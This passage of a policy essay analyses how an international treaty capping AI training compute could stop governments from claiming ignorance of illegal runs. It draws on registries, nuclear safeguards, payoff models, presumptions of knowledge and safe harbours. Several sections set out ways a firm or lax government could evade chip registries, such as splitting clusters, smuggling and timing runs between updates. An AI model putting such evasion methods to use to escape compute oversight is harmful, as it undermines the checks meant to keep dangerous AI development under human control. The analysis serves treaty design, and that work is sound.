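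Britain itself would not currently meet a minimum oversight standard. Its AI testing institute tests models only with the developers' agreement, and the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and several kinds of cyber defence, so money is not the main obstacle. A planned cybersecurity law will cover data centres and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but that requirement would not apply to an illegal training run.

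Negotiating first is defensible, because firms might move their training elsewhere if one country legislated alone. But it means British negotiators will be asking other governments to accept powers that Britain has not yet given its own institute.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the British effort needs the United States and China to take part. That is clearly right for a standard meant to support a compute cap. If neither would accept an audit, the Compact could still be worth having for countries that mainly host data centres, where even a small penalty might lead a government to inspect them.

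## Would mandatory compute registries remove the excuse?

A complete compute registry would stop a government from claiming that it did not know a large cluster of AI chips existed, but the government could still claim that it did not know what the owner was training on them. A compute registry is an official record of who holds large numbers of AI chips, where they are and when they move. Minimum oversight standards need one anyway, because auditors can't pick five data centres at random without a list.

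Suppose the government hosting the firm with 4,000 chips had promised to keep a registry. If the firm's building is on it, the government knew about a cluster large enough to break the cap and has to explain why nobody asked what it was for. If the building is missing, the government may still be telling the truth when it says it didn't know about the training run, but it has to admit a separate breach, its failure to keep the registry it promised.

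The reporting rules in force in the EU and the United States mostly cover models, not chips, so the most detailed example of a compute registry is a proposal.

### Article V of the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues describe their registry in Article V of the draft. It works like this:

1. The duty covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same job.
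2. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state finds all such clusters, brings them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit, and submits a register. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips and how they are connected, with serial numbers "where available".
3. The state updates the register at least every 90 days.
4. It gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The treaty's technical body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it.
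5. Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction.

The threshold of 16 chips comes from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision. Sixteen chips running at 8-bit precision and half their theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the duty to report training runs begins, in 7.3 days, and the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. Unregistered chips could therefore train a reportable model, but breaking the cap with them would be impractical. The threshold would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

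The firm's cluster is 250 times the threshold. If the host had complied, the technical body would have heard about the chips two weeks before they arrived. Another article would have required continuous checks on how the firm used them, possibly including cameras, power measurements and reruns of some of the work. Those checks matter as much as the register, because a list of chips doesn't show what anyone is training.

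The 120-day deadline looks too strict for small clusters. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allow two years for the smallest. So an honest government would probably submit an incomplete register on day 120, and a lax one could cite that register to excuse its own gaps. Scher and colleagues consider staged deadlines, which would fix this, but worry that delay would give states more chances to hide chips.

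An earlier draft treaty was much vaguer. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same cap of 10^24 FLOP and asked each state to "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware". The clause doesn't define "large", set a deadline, or require updates or notice of transfers. A government could list its three best-known data centres and claim to have complied. Miotti recognises that the reporting system must help reveal undeclared sites, but leaves investigators' access to later negotiations.

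A better provision in Miotti's draft requires each state to regularly test a plan for detecting and stopping dangerous AI development, such as a training run about to cross the cap. A six-person office with no right to enter a data centre would struggle to pass a serious test.

### How nuclear accounting works

Nuclear safeguards are the closest working model. Under the IAEA's model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, each state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. According to an IAEA article on these systems, the basic idea was that a national organisation would "as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards".

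Nuclear material accounts resemble a warehouse's stock records. The state divides its facilities into areas and measures what enters and leaves each one. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 50 and ships 30. The books should show 120. If a physical count finds 118, two kilograms are unaccounted for. International inspectors take their own measurements and report the amount missing, with a margin of error, because no measurement of nuclear material is exact.

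Inspectors don't have to prove that anyone diverted material. The IAEA's board can act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", and it can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council. A state therefore gains little by keeping chaotic accounts. In practice the agency is more cautious. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that it seems to save such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. (Baker also led the 2025 paper on verifying AI agreements.)

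Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under these agreements. The serious failures involved undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in the early 1990s at secret sites that the inspection system was not designed to find. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider rights.

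The International Atomic Energy Agency still relies heavily on outside information to know where to look. It has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the Security Council after the Gulf War. This is a discouraging precedent for a chip registry, because a government that wants deniability will leave out the clusters that matter.

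False or careless reports can still help inspectors. Baker points out that a state required to report details has to tell more detailed lies, which are easier to check. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents indicated that it was for filtering acid. Similarly, a government that registered the firm's 4,000 chips as a weather-forecasting centre would have to report their type and how they were connected, and inspectors could compare both with what a forecaster would need.

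### What carries over to chips

Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects, many with serial numbers, while uranium can be a powder or a residue in a pipe. Baker describes a check in which inspectors choose serial numbers at random from the register and the operator has to produce those chips.

The sample can be small. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips at a site and the operator has secretly removed 4,000. Each randomly picked chip has a 96% chance of still being there, so the chance that inspectors find none missing in *n* picks is 0.96^*n*. This falls below 10% at 57 picks. If the operator removed only 400 chips, inspectors would need about 575 picks. Baker also suggests making sites hold chips for a minimum period, so that an operator can't explain every gap by saying that the chips have just left.

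Random sampling can detect registered chips that have gone missing, but not chips that nobody ever registered, which are the greater worry with a lax government. The nuclear practice of comparing the sender's figures with the receiver's is more useful. If a distributor sold 4,000 chips to a buyer in the host country and that buyer isn't in the register, somebody has to explain the difference.

The IAEA trains officials who run national systems for tracking nuclear material, and in 2024 it began a new cycle of COMPASS, a programme that helps states build these systems. A similar programme for chips would make it harder for a government to blame an empty register on a lack of skill.

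Other parts of the nuclear system have no equivalent for chips. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and inspectors can find particles by wiping a wall long after someone has moved the material, but chips leave no comparable trace. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. People can use chips in another country over the internet, so even a perfect register of owners and locations would not identify the users.

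One exemption in the nuclear system would be a poor model for compute registries. States with very little nuclear material could sign a protocol that suspended their duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out checks in those states. The IAEA's board approved a stricter version in 2005. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 13 states still had the old protocol in force in June 2025, and the agency could no longer draw any conclusion about their compliance.

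Most countries excused from registering chips because they have hardly any are probably harmless. But the exemption would make such a country an attractive place to build an unregistered data centre. A compute treaty could avoid this by ending the exemption automatically when the country imports its first large batch of chips.

### How a lax government could leave gaps

Under Article V, each state "ensures" that all large clusters are in declared facilities, with no exception for clusters the government failed to notice. The host might argue, though, that "ensures" only means making its best efforts, which is how the Seabed Chamber read similar words.

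The draft openly requires less of states for smaller groups of chips. They need only "make reasonable efforts to monitor the sale and aggregation of AI chips", so that they notice if someone assembles a new cluster. This brings back the familiar argument about what a state could reasonably have done. A government with only two registry clerks could claim that its efforts were reasonable because the clerks had read every form they received.

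Suppose a firm places 15 H100s in each of 26 buildings. No single site exceeds the threshold, but the 390 chips together could reach 10^24 FLOP in thirty days. They would cost about $12 million at 2025 prices. The firm would be breaking the rules, because chips that work on the same job count as one cluster wherever they are. But the host would have to notice the connection between 26 small purchases, and its duty to look for such patterns is only a duty of reasonable effort. (The calculation is generous to the firm, since chips in separate buildings would probably train a model less efficiently.)

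Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register every such chip and every sale. They decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once states have listed the clusters, and because whistleblowers could report new ones. That is a sensible compromise if governments are honest, but it relies on the host's effort where violations are hardest to see. Smuggling makes the problem worse, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

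A government could also neglect the register in less obvious ways. It could record what owners declare without checking it against customs records, or report that serial numbers were not available. It could also be slow to update the register. The firm needed thirty days for its run, so it could assemble a cluster, train the model and dismantle the cluster between updates 90 days apart. The rule on advance notice of transfers should prevent this, but the state can't give notice of a delivery it hasn't heard about.

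Article V's best safeguard lets other countries watch the search for chips as it happens. They can accompany domestic officials on inspections and check documents and inventories. Foreign observers would quickly notice if officials never visited an industrial estate with a large new power connection. That would give them evidence that the government chose not to look, which a verifier could rarely get from a finished register.

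### Checks that don't depend on the host

Outsiders can also look for missing entries themselves. Scher and colleagues rate how useful various methods would be to international verifiers for clusters of different sizes. The table combines some of their ratings with assessments of each method's readiness, mostly by Ansari and Baker and colleagues.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | Readiness |
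|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Records exist, but verifiers would need access |
| Electricity use | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful | Ready for finding large users, not for identifying AI training |
| Satellite images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful | In use, but only as a supplement to other methods |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Ready, with uncertain results |
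| Location tracking by chip software | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Needs updates that owners can refuse |
| Counters built into chips | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Needs research and development |

The firm's 4,000 chips fall between the first two sizes. At 700 watts each, they draw 2.8 megawatts before cooling, which might not stand out among ordinary factories. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all aluminium smelters in case someone has turned one into a secret data centre, but such visits make sense only for finding far larger data centres. Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring electricity use would raise false alarms.

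Sales records would probably be the best check on a cluster of this size. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, so a verifier could learn a lot by comparing one company's sales with the register. This works even if the national registry is idle, but it works less well for the two countries that matter most. Nvidia is American, so the United States could obstruct access to records that would reveal gaps in its own register, and China is developing its own supply chain.

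The draft tries to solve this problem by monitoring the factories. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication to its installation in a declared facility, and any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. That would make future registers much harder to falsify, but it would not find chips that buyers already had.

Whistleblowers are the other method that works at every size. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A firm that needed only a handful of trusted engineers would be fairly safe from exposure. In the example, the engineer's story was convincing because chip sales and satellite pictures supported it.

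Mechanisms inside the chips could eventually give verifiers much more information, and Ansari compares three designs. One would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, each tracking how much computing the owner was still allowed to do. They would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip. The cheapest would use performance counters that H100s already contain, but these were meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them.

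Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around such mechanisms until research makes substantial progress. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about old chips. They think engineers could fit a secure design to existing chips within one or two years once the design exists, provided that states had already tracked those chips. This is a reason to start a register before a secure design is ready.

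### What a registry does to the government's choice

In the earlier payoff model, a registry would mainly raise *q*, the chance that other countries can show that the government knew. The checks by outsiders would raise *d*, the chance that they detect a violation at all. The other values, including the −1 for stopping the run, stay the same.

| Change | q | d | Payoff from not looking |
|---|---|---|---|
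| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Outside checks only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.45 |
| Registry only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.75 |

When *q* is 0.5, a government caught after not looking faces an average sanction of 22.5 (half of 40 plus half of 5). If outsiders catch 60% of violations, the expected sanction is 13.5, which exceeds the 10 that a run is worth. Because a firm attempts a run half the time, the government's expected payoff from not looking is −1.75, and it does better to monitor its firms and stop them. Neither the higher *q* nor the higher detection rate is enough alone, and with *q* at 0.5, detection has to rise above about 53%.

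The value of 0.5 is optimistic. A missing entry proves that the government kept a bad register, not that it knew about the run. The model therefore relies on other countries often punishing a bad register as severely as knowledge of the run. Whether they would depends largely on what the treaty says about incomplete registers.

A registry would also help with governments that secretly monitor their firms, a case that minimum standards handled badly. If outsiders detect 60% of violations, a 33% chance of proving that such a government knew is enough to make it stop the run, compared with 57% without a registry. Keeping copies of the register abroad would make that level of proof easier to reach.

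The effect again depends on how much the country would gain. A country that gains only 2 from a run would prefer to stop it once *q* passed about 0.14, so even a mediocre registry might be enough. A country that gains 20 would still choose not to look until outsiders detected almost 98% of violations, even with *q* at 0.5.

### Secrecy

Governments and firms may object that a registry would reveal too much, since it would list the location of every important AI data centre in the country and the number of chips in each. Baker replies that states have accepted similar or worse exposure before. Nearly all of them disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But this openness took time to develop. In the talks that produced the first agreements in 1972, the Soviet Union refused inspections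 for fear of espionage, so the two sides relied on satellites. They accepted regular on-site inspections only in later treaties.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA is not allowed to pass what it learns about one country to another. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. France's register would therefore go to both Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues also see an advantage in concentrating chips in known places, because other countries could disable them more easily if a state kept violating the treaty, so a government could reasonably regard its register as a list of targets.

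This objection matters for deniability because it gives honest governments a reason to leave entries out. If several loyal members of the treaty omitted their military data centres, a lax government's omissions would look less suspicious. The IAEA's model agreement offers a partial answer by letting inspectors examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, without the documents leaving the country. Inspectors could check the most sensitive register entries in the same way, but the United States and China might then be less confident in the results.

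### Would arms control for AI work at all?

Sceptics of AI arms control could accept all this and still doubt that a registry would stay useful for long. Ansari says that better algorithms, training spread across many sites and states' concern for their sovereignty threaten any control based on compute. A few companies now make nearly all the important chips, and that may change before the best monitoring technology is ready.

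Algorithmic progress is the most serious problem for a registry. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, in three years 16 chips will do what takes 432 today. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to fall to 8 chips, and they would restrict research on better algorithms to slow the trend. Lower thresholds would cover many more owners and make honest mistakes more common, so a missing entry would be weaker evidence of the government's intentions.

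Baker is cautiously optimistic, mainly because the nuclear system also began with large gaps. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones and have had no known major failures. Baker therefore recommends building a limited system first, with powers that states can quickly expand when they have the political will. But it took Iraq's secret programme to persuade governments to strengthen nuclear inspections, and a comparable failure with AI might be harder to reverse.

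A limited registry could come before a cap. Scher and colleagues outline an early stage in which the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres. Each government would have to find out what its own firms had built before it could send the first report.

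## Should a state that fails to monitor be presumed to have known?

A state that fails to monitor should probably be presumed to have known of a violation, as long as an honest government can rebut the presumption and a government that reports a violation does better than one that hides it. This presumption would treat the state as having known unless it proves otherwise. One of the judges in the Corfu Channel case proposed a very similar rule.

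Alvarez (1949), in *Separate opinion by Judge Alvarez*, agreed with the majority, which inferred from the circumstances that Albania knew about the mines. But he wanted a general rule that would treat a state as aware of harmful acts, or as having "a duty to have known" about them, in any part of its territory where it has local authorities. He insisted that this was "not a presumption" but a consequence of sovereignty. In practice it would work like a presumption, because a state that says it was unaware would have to prove that it was. He gave an act by a submarine as an example of a case where watching would have been useless.

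Alvarez's rule would count against the government in the earlier example, with its six-person AI office, because the rule depends on whether the state has any local authorities in the area, not on whether it has AI inspectors. The area around the firm's leased building presumably has a town council, a tax office and a grid operator, and a government can hardly do without those the way it can do without AI inspectors.

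However, Alvarez also thought that a state's duty to keep watch depends on its means. He pointed out that the United States and many Latin American countries couldn't effectively watch their entire coasts, and he cited a 1907 Hague convention that requires no more vigilance than a state's means allow. This again raises the problem of a state that lacks the capacity to monitor because it chose not to build it. His opinion is also weak authority, because he believed that the Court should update old rules and create new ones where none existed, so his rule is best read as a proposal.

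*Corfu Channel Case*, a comment in a law journal, uses a similar presumption to explain why the Court accepted that Albania knew of the mines but not that it had helped to lay them. On this account, the law presumes that a state knows what happens on its territory and that states do not commit wrongful acts. This explanation goes further than the judgment, because the Court expressly refused to shift the burden of proof.

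### Four strengths of rule

A treaty could treat a state's knowledge in at least four ways. The table starts with the mildest.

| Rule | What the accuser must prove | What the host can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inference | Facts from which a court may conclude that the host knew | The facts and the conclusion |
| Rebuttable presumption | The violation and the host's failure to monitor | Both of these, and whether it knew |
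| Irrebuttable presumption | The violation and the host's failure to monitor | Both of these, but not whether it knew |
| Strict responsibility | The violation | Only the violation |

Existing law roughly permits courts to infer that a state knew, but this favors a government that deliberately avoids monitoring, because there is little evidence to infer from. A rebuttable presumption makes that lack of evidence count against the government. Once the accuser shows that the run took place and that the host state was not monitoring properly, the host has to rebut the presumption that it knew.

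An irrebuttable presumption avoids a long argument, but it would also condemn a government that can prove its innocence. Strict responsibility goes further and holds even governments that monitored well responsible. States have accepted it in at least one field. Under a 1972 convention, a state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground from objects launched into space from its territory, even if a private firm launched them. But a training run is easier to miss than a rocket launch. Strict responsibility also faces Arlen's objection to strict liability for companies, because every violation that the state's own inspectors uncover and report adds to its liability.

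### What the draft treaty assumes

The presumption in the draft by Scher and colleagues concerns the firm's aim, not the government's knowledge.

Article I requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of artificial superintelligence within its jurisdiction. Under Article II(2)(a), AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The firm is therefore treated as having tried to build a superintelligence, whatever its actual aim, and the host as having failed to prevent it. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP almost certainly isn't one, but the host can't use that to argue that Article I doesn't cover the firm's run.

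On this reading, Article I comes close to strict responsibility, since it does not mention what the host knew. The host would answer that "prevents" only requires its best efforts. The assumption about the firm's aim has no wording that allows rebuttal. It is a little odd that the draft is so severe about a firm's intentions but contains no assumption about a government that never asked what the firm was doing.

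| Clause | Duty | Does the host gain from not discovering the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Article I | "Prevents" the development of superintelligence | No, unless this means only best efforts |
| Article IV(1) | Does "not permit" runs above the cap | Perhaps, if permission requires knowledge |
| Article IV(2) | Reports large runs before they begin | No, on its face |
| Article IV(2)(g) | Reports and halts a run that it "discovers" | Yes |
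| Article V(2) | Makes "reasonable efforts" to notice new clusters of chips | Yes, if a court considers only the means it has |

Article IV(2)(g) is the worst of these. It applies whether the government discovers the run through its own checks "or otherwise", so a tip from an engineer would count. But a government that discovers a run halfway through has already failed in its duty to report it beforehand. Reporting it then means admitting a violation, and the draft offers nothing in return. Once the Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require more monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. That article doesn't distinguish between a government that reported its own violation and one that others caught.

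Adding a few words to the reporting duty would remove part of the problem. The duty could apply when a party "discovers, or would have discovered through the oversight this agreement requires", a run above the limits. A government that had arranged not to see such a run couldn't report it, but its failure to do so would be a breach.

### A sample clause

A fuller version might read like this:

1. This article applies if a training run above the cap takes place in a party's territory and, when the run began, that party had failed its latest oversight audit, had left the chips off its register, or was refusing an inspection that the treaty allows.
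2. The other parties shall treat that party as having known of the run, unless it shows by clear and convincing evidence that no responsible official knew, and that the oversight required by the treaty would not have revealed the run.
3. A party may not rely on a lack of laws, staff or money, unless it had asked for international help and was still waiting for it.
4. A party that finds a run, halts it and reports it within three days, before anyone else has given notice of it, shall face no more than a reduced penalty. It must also secure the model and open its records.
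5. Nothing in this article is evidence for the purpose of using force.

The triggers in the first paragraph are deliberately limited to facts that outsiders can establish without searching a ministry. Baker and colleagues mention the last trigger, refusal to cooperate. They note that a verifier could presume that a state which refuses has violated the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty could make the refusal itself a violation. This trigger is also the fairest, because a government refusing an inspection can change its mind at any time.

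Proving that no official knew is hard, since nobody can produce evidence of an absence, but the host could open the files of the relevant offices and let investigators interview the staff. It is more practical to prove the second point, that a fully staffed agency would have missed the run too. If the firm had forged its records well enough to fool a competent inspector, the host could present the forgeries as evidence.

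If a state had no inspectors, often nobody will know what difference they would have made. Under the seabed mining opinion, the victim bears that uncertainty, while the sample clause shifts it to the government that created it.

The host in the example would lose. A government with six officials, no reporting law and no right of entry can't show that proper oversight would have failed, since asking the firm for its training records would probably have been enough. A poor country that had requested international monitors eight months earlier, and was still waiting, could argue its case under the third paragraph. A country with a good inspectorate and a complete register would face the presumption only if it was refusing an inspection.

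### Goods from Xinjiang

The United States already applies a presumption of this kind at its border. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, customs officials presume that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region is the product of forced labour, and they refuse it entry. The presumption also covers goods from listed companies. Troutman Pepper Locke's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026) puts their number at 187. The reason for the presumption is similar to that in the Corfu case, since outsiders can't freely inspect factories in Xinjiang and direct proof is mostly unavailable.

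When customs stops an importer's goods, the importer can make two arguments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *ACE Protest Model FAQ Updated Regarding Forced Labor* (2026). It can accept that the law applies and provide "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labour. Or it can show that the law doesn't apply, because nothing in its supply chain came from Xinjiang or a listed company. Holland & Knight (2026) warn importers to be clear about which argument they are making. Only the first rebuts the presumption of forced labour, and it has to meet what Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) call one of the highest standards of proof in American trade law.

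*CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) reports that officials have reviewed more than 18,000 shipments, worth $3.81 billion, since 2022. Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* reports that they released an average of about half of the shipments they detained before the Trump administration took over in 2025, and about 35% when that year is included. These rates do not show how many importers rebutted the presumption, because customs also releases goods that the presumption doesn't cover, such as a shirt made with Texas cotton. An importer can usually document where cotton was grown more easily than it can prove how workers in a closed region were treated, so I would be surprised if rebuttals made up most of the releases.

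A government accused under a compute treaty would likewise dispute the trigger before trying to prove its own ignorance. It would argue that the run stayed under the cap, that the chips were on the register or that the auditors were unfair. So the treaty needs an independent reviewer for the trigger. In the American system, courts do this. When Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker, challenged the refusal to take it off the list of companies, the U.S. Court of International Trade granted part of its motion and denied the rest.

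Mondaq's article also suggests that American officials may not have enough staff to apply the strict standard of proof consistently. With a presumption, the accuser would not have to prove that the state knew, but staff would still have to review the rebuttals.

The American law has two advantages that a treaty would lack. First, customs officers hold the goods during the dispute, and importers have 180 days to protest. The draft treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify, which is far too short for a serious rebuttal. A treaty could similarly keep the suspect chips switched off until the host state has answered. Second, an importer can drop a supplier in Xinjiang and buy elsewhere, whereas a government can't swap its territory for one that is easier to supervise. It can, however, refuse to host a large data centre until it has the means to inspect it.

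### What a presumption does to the government's choice

In the payoff model, a presumption of knowledge raises *q*, the chance that others can treat the government as having known. Suppose that *q* for a government that didn't look rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the same value as for a government that looked and did nothing. In the base case, the payoff from not looking is then −1.6, which is worse than the −1 from stopping the run, so the government does better to look.

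The presumption works only if outsiders detect more than about 36% of violations, because it can't help with a run that nobody has found. That threshold depends heavily on how much the country gains from a violation.

| Value of a run to the state | Payoff from not looking | Detection rate above which stopping is better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5.6 | 12% |
| 10 | −1.6 | 36% |
| 20 | 3.4 | 67% |

A presumption of knowledge is almost certainly enough for a country that only hosts a foreign firm's data centre, but it probably isn't enough for a leading AI power unless detection improves a lot.

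How often governments can rebut the presumption also matters. With detection at 40%, *q* has to stay above 0.71 for the presumption to work. If governments escaped it as often as detained shipments have left American ports, *q* would be between 0.5 and 0.65, and the payoff from not looking would be between 0.5 and −0.55, which is better than −1. The comparison is loose, because many of those shipments may never have fallen under the presumption, but it suggests that a clause that allows many excuses would achieve very little.

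An irrebuttable rule would raise *q* to 1 and lower the payoff from not looking to −3. But it could also harm honest governments if it ignored how well they had monitored, as strict responsibility does. If inspectors miss one run in five, a government that monitors in good faith has a payoff of −1.6 under strict responsibility, compared with about −0.3 if its good record keeps *q* at 0.1. A government that expects to do its duty would therefore have good reason to prefer the milder rule when deciding whether to join.

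The effect of a presumption would also depend on who applied it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, has a council of 15 that decides most matters by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no veto. That council could, at least on paper, apply the presumption to a great power, although a great power might refuse to join for that reason.

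### The safe harbour

In the model so far, a government loses nothing by stopping a run and reporting it. Suppose instead that each reported violation lowers its payoff by 2, perhaps through a fine, extra inspections or embarrassment. The payoff from looking and stopping the run then falls from −1 to −2. That is worse than the −1.6 from not looking, so the government does better by staying ignorant even though the presumption penalizes it for doing so.

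This is the argument for a safe harbour, which reduces or removes the penalty for a state that finds, stops and reports a violation itself. In the base case, the government's loss from a reported violation must stay below 1.2, or it will be tempted to stop looking. Embarrassment alone might reach that limit, in which case a treaty would have to offer something positive, such as fewer routine inspections the following year. Better detection by outsiders raises the limit. If they catch 60% of violations, the payoff from not looking is −4.9, and the government could lose as much as 7.8 from a reported violation and still have reason to look.

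Imposing some penalty makes sense where possible, for the reason Arlen and Kraakman gave about companies. A government that faces no penalty has less reason to discourage its firms from attempting training runs.

A government could also abuse a safe harbour by watching a run for 29 days, reporting it on the thirtieth and keeping the model. The sample clause therefore requires the government to report within three days of finding the run and to secure the model. A lower penalty for early reports would also help, though outsiders will often struggle to establish the day the government found the run. Inspection records with copies abroad would make that date easier to establish.

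### Honest governments

A presumption of knowledge will be wrong most often about governments that are poor, new or badly organised. Judge Zoričić raised this problem in a declaration attached to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949). He observed that Albania's government in 1946 was new and had no experience of international practice, so it was difficult to infer anything from its behaviour. Krylov wrote more bluntly that one "cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities".

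The sample clause partly addresses this by counting a request for help in the state's favour. Combined with the monitoring service that Trager and colleagues proposed, it would give a poor country a cheap way to protect itself. The clause does less for a government that is merely chaotic, which may have forgotten to ask and would suffer as a result. That seems acceptable if there are thousands of AI chips in the country, but harsh if there are only 20.

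A treaty could also avoid the question of what a state knew. If a violation occurred after a state failed to monitor, the treaty could penalize that failure as heavily as proven knowledge. The incentives would be the same as under a presumption of knowledge, but nobody would have to accuse a foreign government of lying based on a legal assumption. Krylov's objection would be much weaker, because the state would be answering for something it demonstrably failed to do.

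The case for keeping a presumption is mainly practical. Governments and courts already think in terms of knowledge, and they treat a careless state far less severely than one that knew. Negotiators might agree more readily to presume knowledge than to punish carelessness just as hard. But punishing carelessness just as hard would be the cleaner rule if they were willing to accept it.

### Pretexts for force

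The most dangerous use of a presumption would be to justify an attack. Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them where there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Article II already assumes that an unauthorised run has that aim. If the host state were also presumed to have known about the run, it would count as having knowingly sheltered the attempt. The attacker would have proved only that the run took place and that the host's AI office was inadequate, not that the run was aimed at superintelligence or that the host knew about it.

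The draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and bars parties from using them as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. But the requirement to try sanctions and diplomacy first does not apply in "time-sensitive situations", and a thirty-day training run is plainly one. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

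Some governments already claim a similar right outside any AI treaty. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state may use force in self-defence against an armed group in another country if that country's government will not or cannot deal with the threat. The United States relied on it in 2014 to justify strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Other governments, including those of Mexico and Brazil, have questioned whether the doctrine is lawful.

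If the "unwilling or unable" doctrine applied to AI, ignorance would not protect a state. A government that failed to stop an illegal training run would seem unable if it couldn't afford enough officials, and unwilling if it could but chose not to hire them. However, the doctrine concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not one. Article XII is meant to address this by asserting that self-defence against superintelligence may require pre-emptive action, a claim many international lawyers would dispute.

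In the Corfu case, the International Court of Justice let a victim state rely more freely on inference, but did not let it gather evidence by force. Britain swept the channel for mines in November 1946 against Albania's clearly expressed wishes, saying that it needed to secure the mines before anybody removed them. The Court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. It described the right of intervention that Britain claimed as "the manifestation of a policy of force", although it accepted Albania's failures after the explosions as extenuating circumstances.

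The last paragraph of the sample clause is based on the same reasoning. A presumption may be enough to justify measures that other countries can reverse if the host later proves its innocence, such as sanctions, extra inspections or an order to switch off chips, but not an air strike, which they can't reverse.

### Concealment

American strategists debated a similar question about nuclear material in the 2000s. Robert Gallucci, a former US negotiator with North Korea, suggested in 2006 that the United States might threaten to retaliate against a country whose nuclear material ended up in a terrorist bomb, even if its government had only been negligent. He hoped fear of retaliation would make governments guard their material better.

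In a 2008 report, Michael Levi, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, opposed threatening to punish states whose negligence allows nuclear material to be stolen. A government that discovers a theft is best placed to help find the material, and it has to raise the alarm quickly. If it expects to be punished for the loss, it has a reason to say nothing. The threat is also hard to believe when the negligent country has nuclear weapons.

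Levi's worry applies readily to AI. Suppose a government has failed to monitor its firms, and an official learns of an illegal run the day after it ends. If the government reports the run and the presumption applies, it is certain to face the average sanction of 33. If it keeps quiet, other countries have a 40% chance of finding out, so its expected loss is 13.2, and it also keeps the model. A presumption without a safe harbour for late discoveries would therefore give a negligent government an incentive to conceal the run.

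The safe harbour would have to be generous to prevent this. If reporting means giving up a model worth 10, the government does better to conceal the run unless the penalty for a late report is below 3.2. Leniency about late reports also weakens the incentive to monitor. The treaty should probably still lean towards leniency, because a copied model can't be recalled and even a late warning may arrive before the weights have spread.

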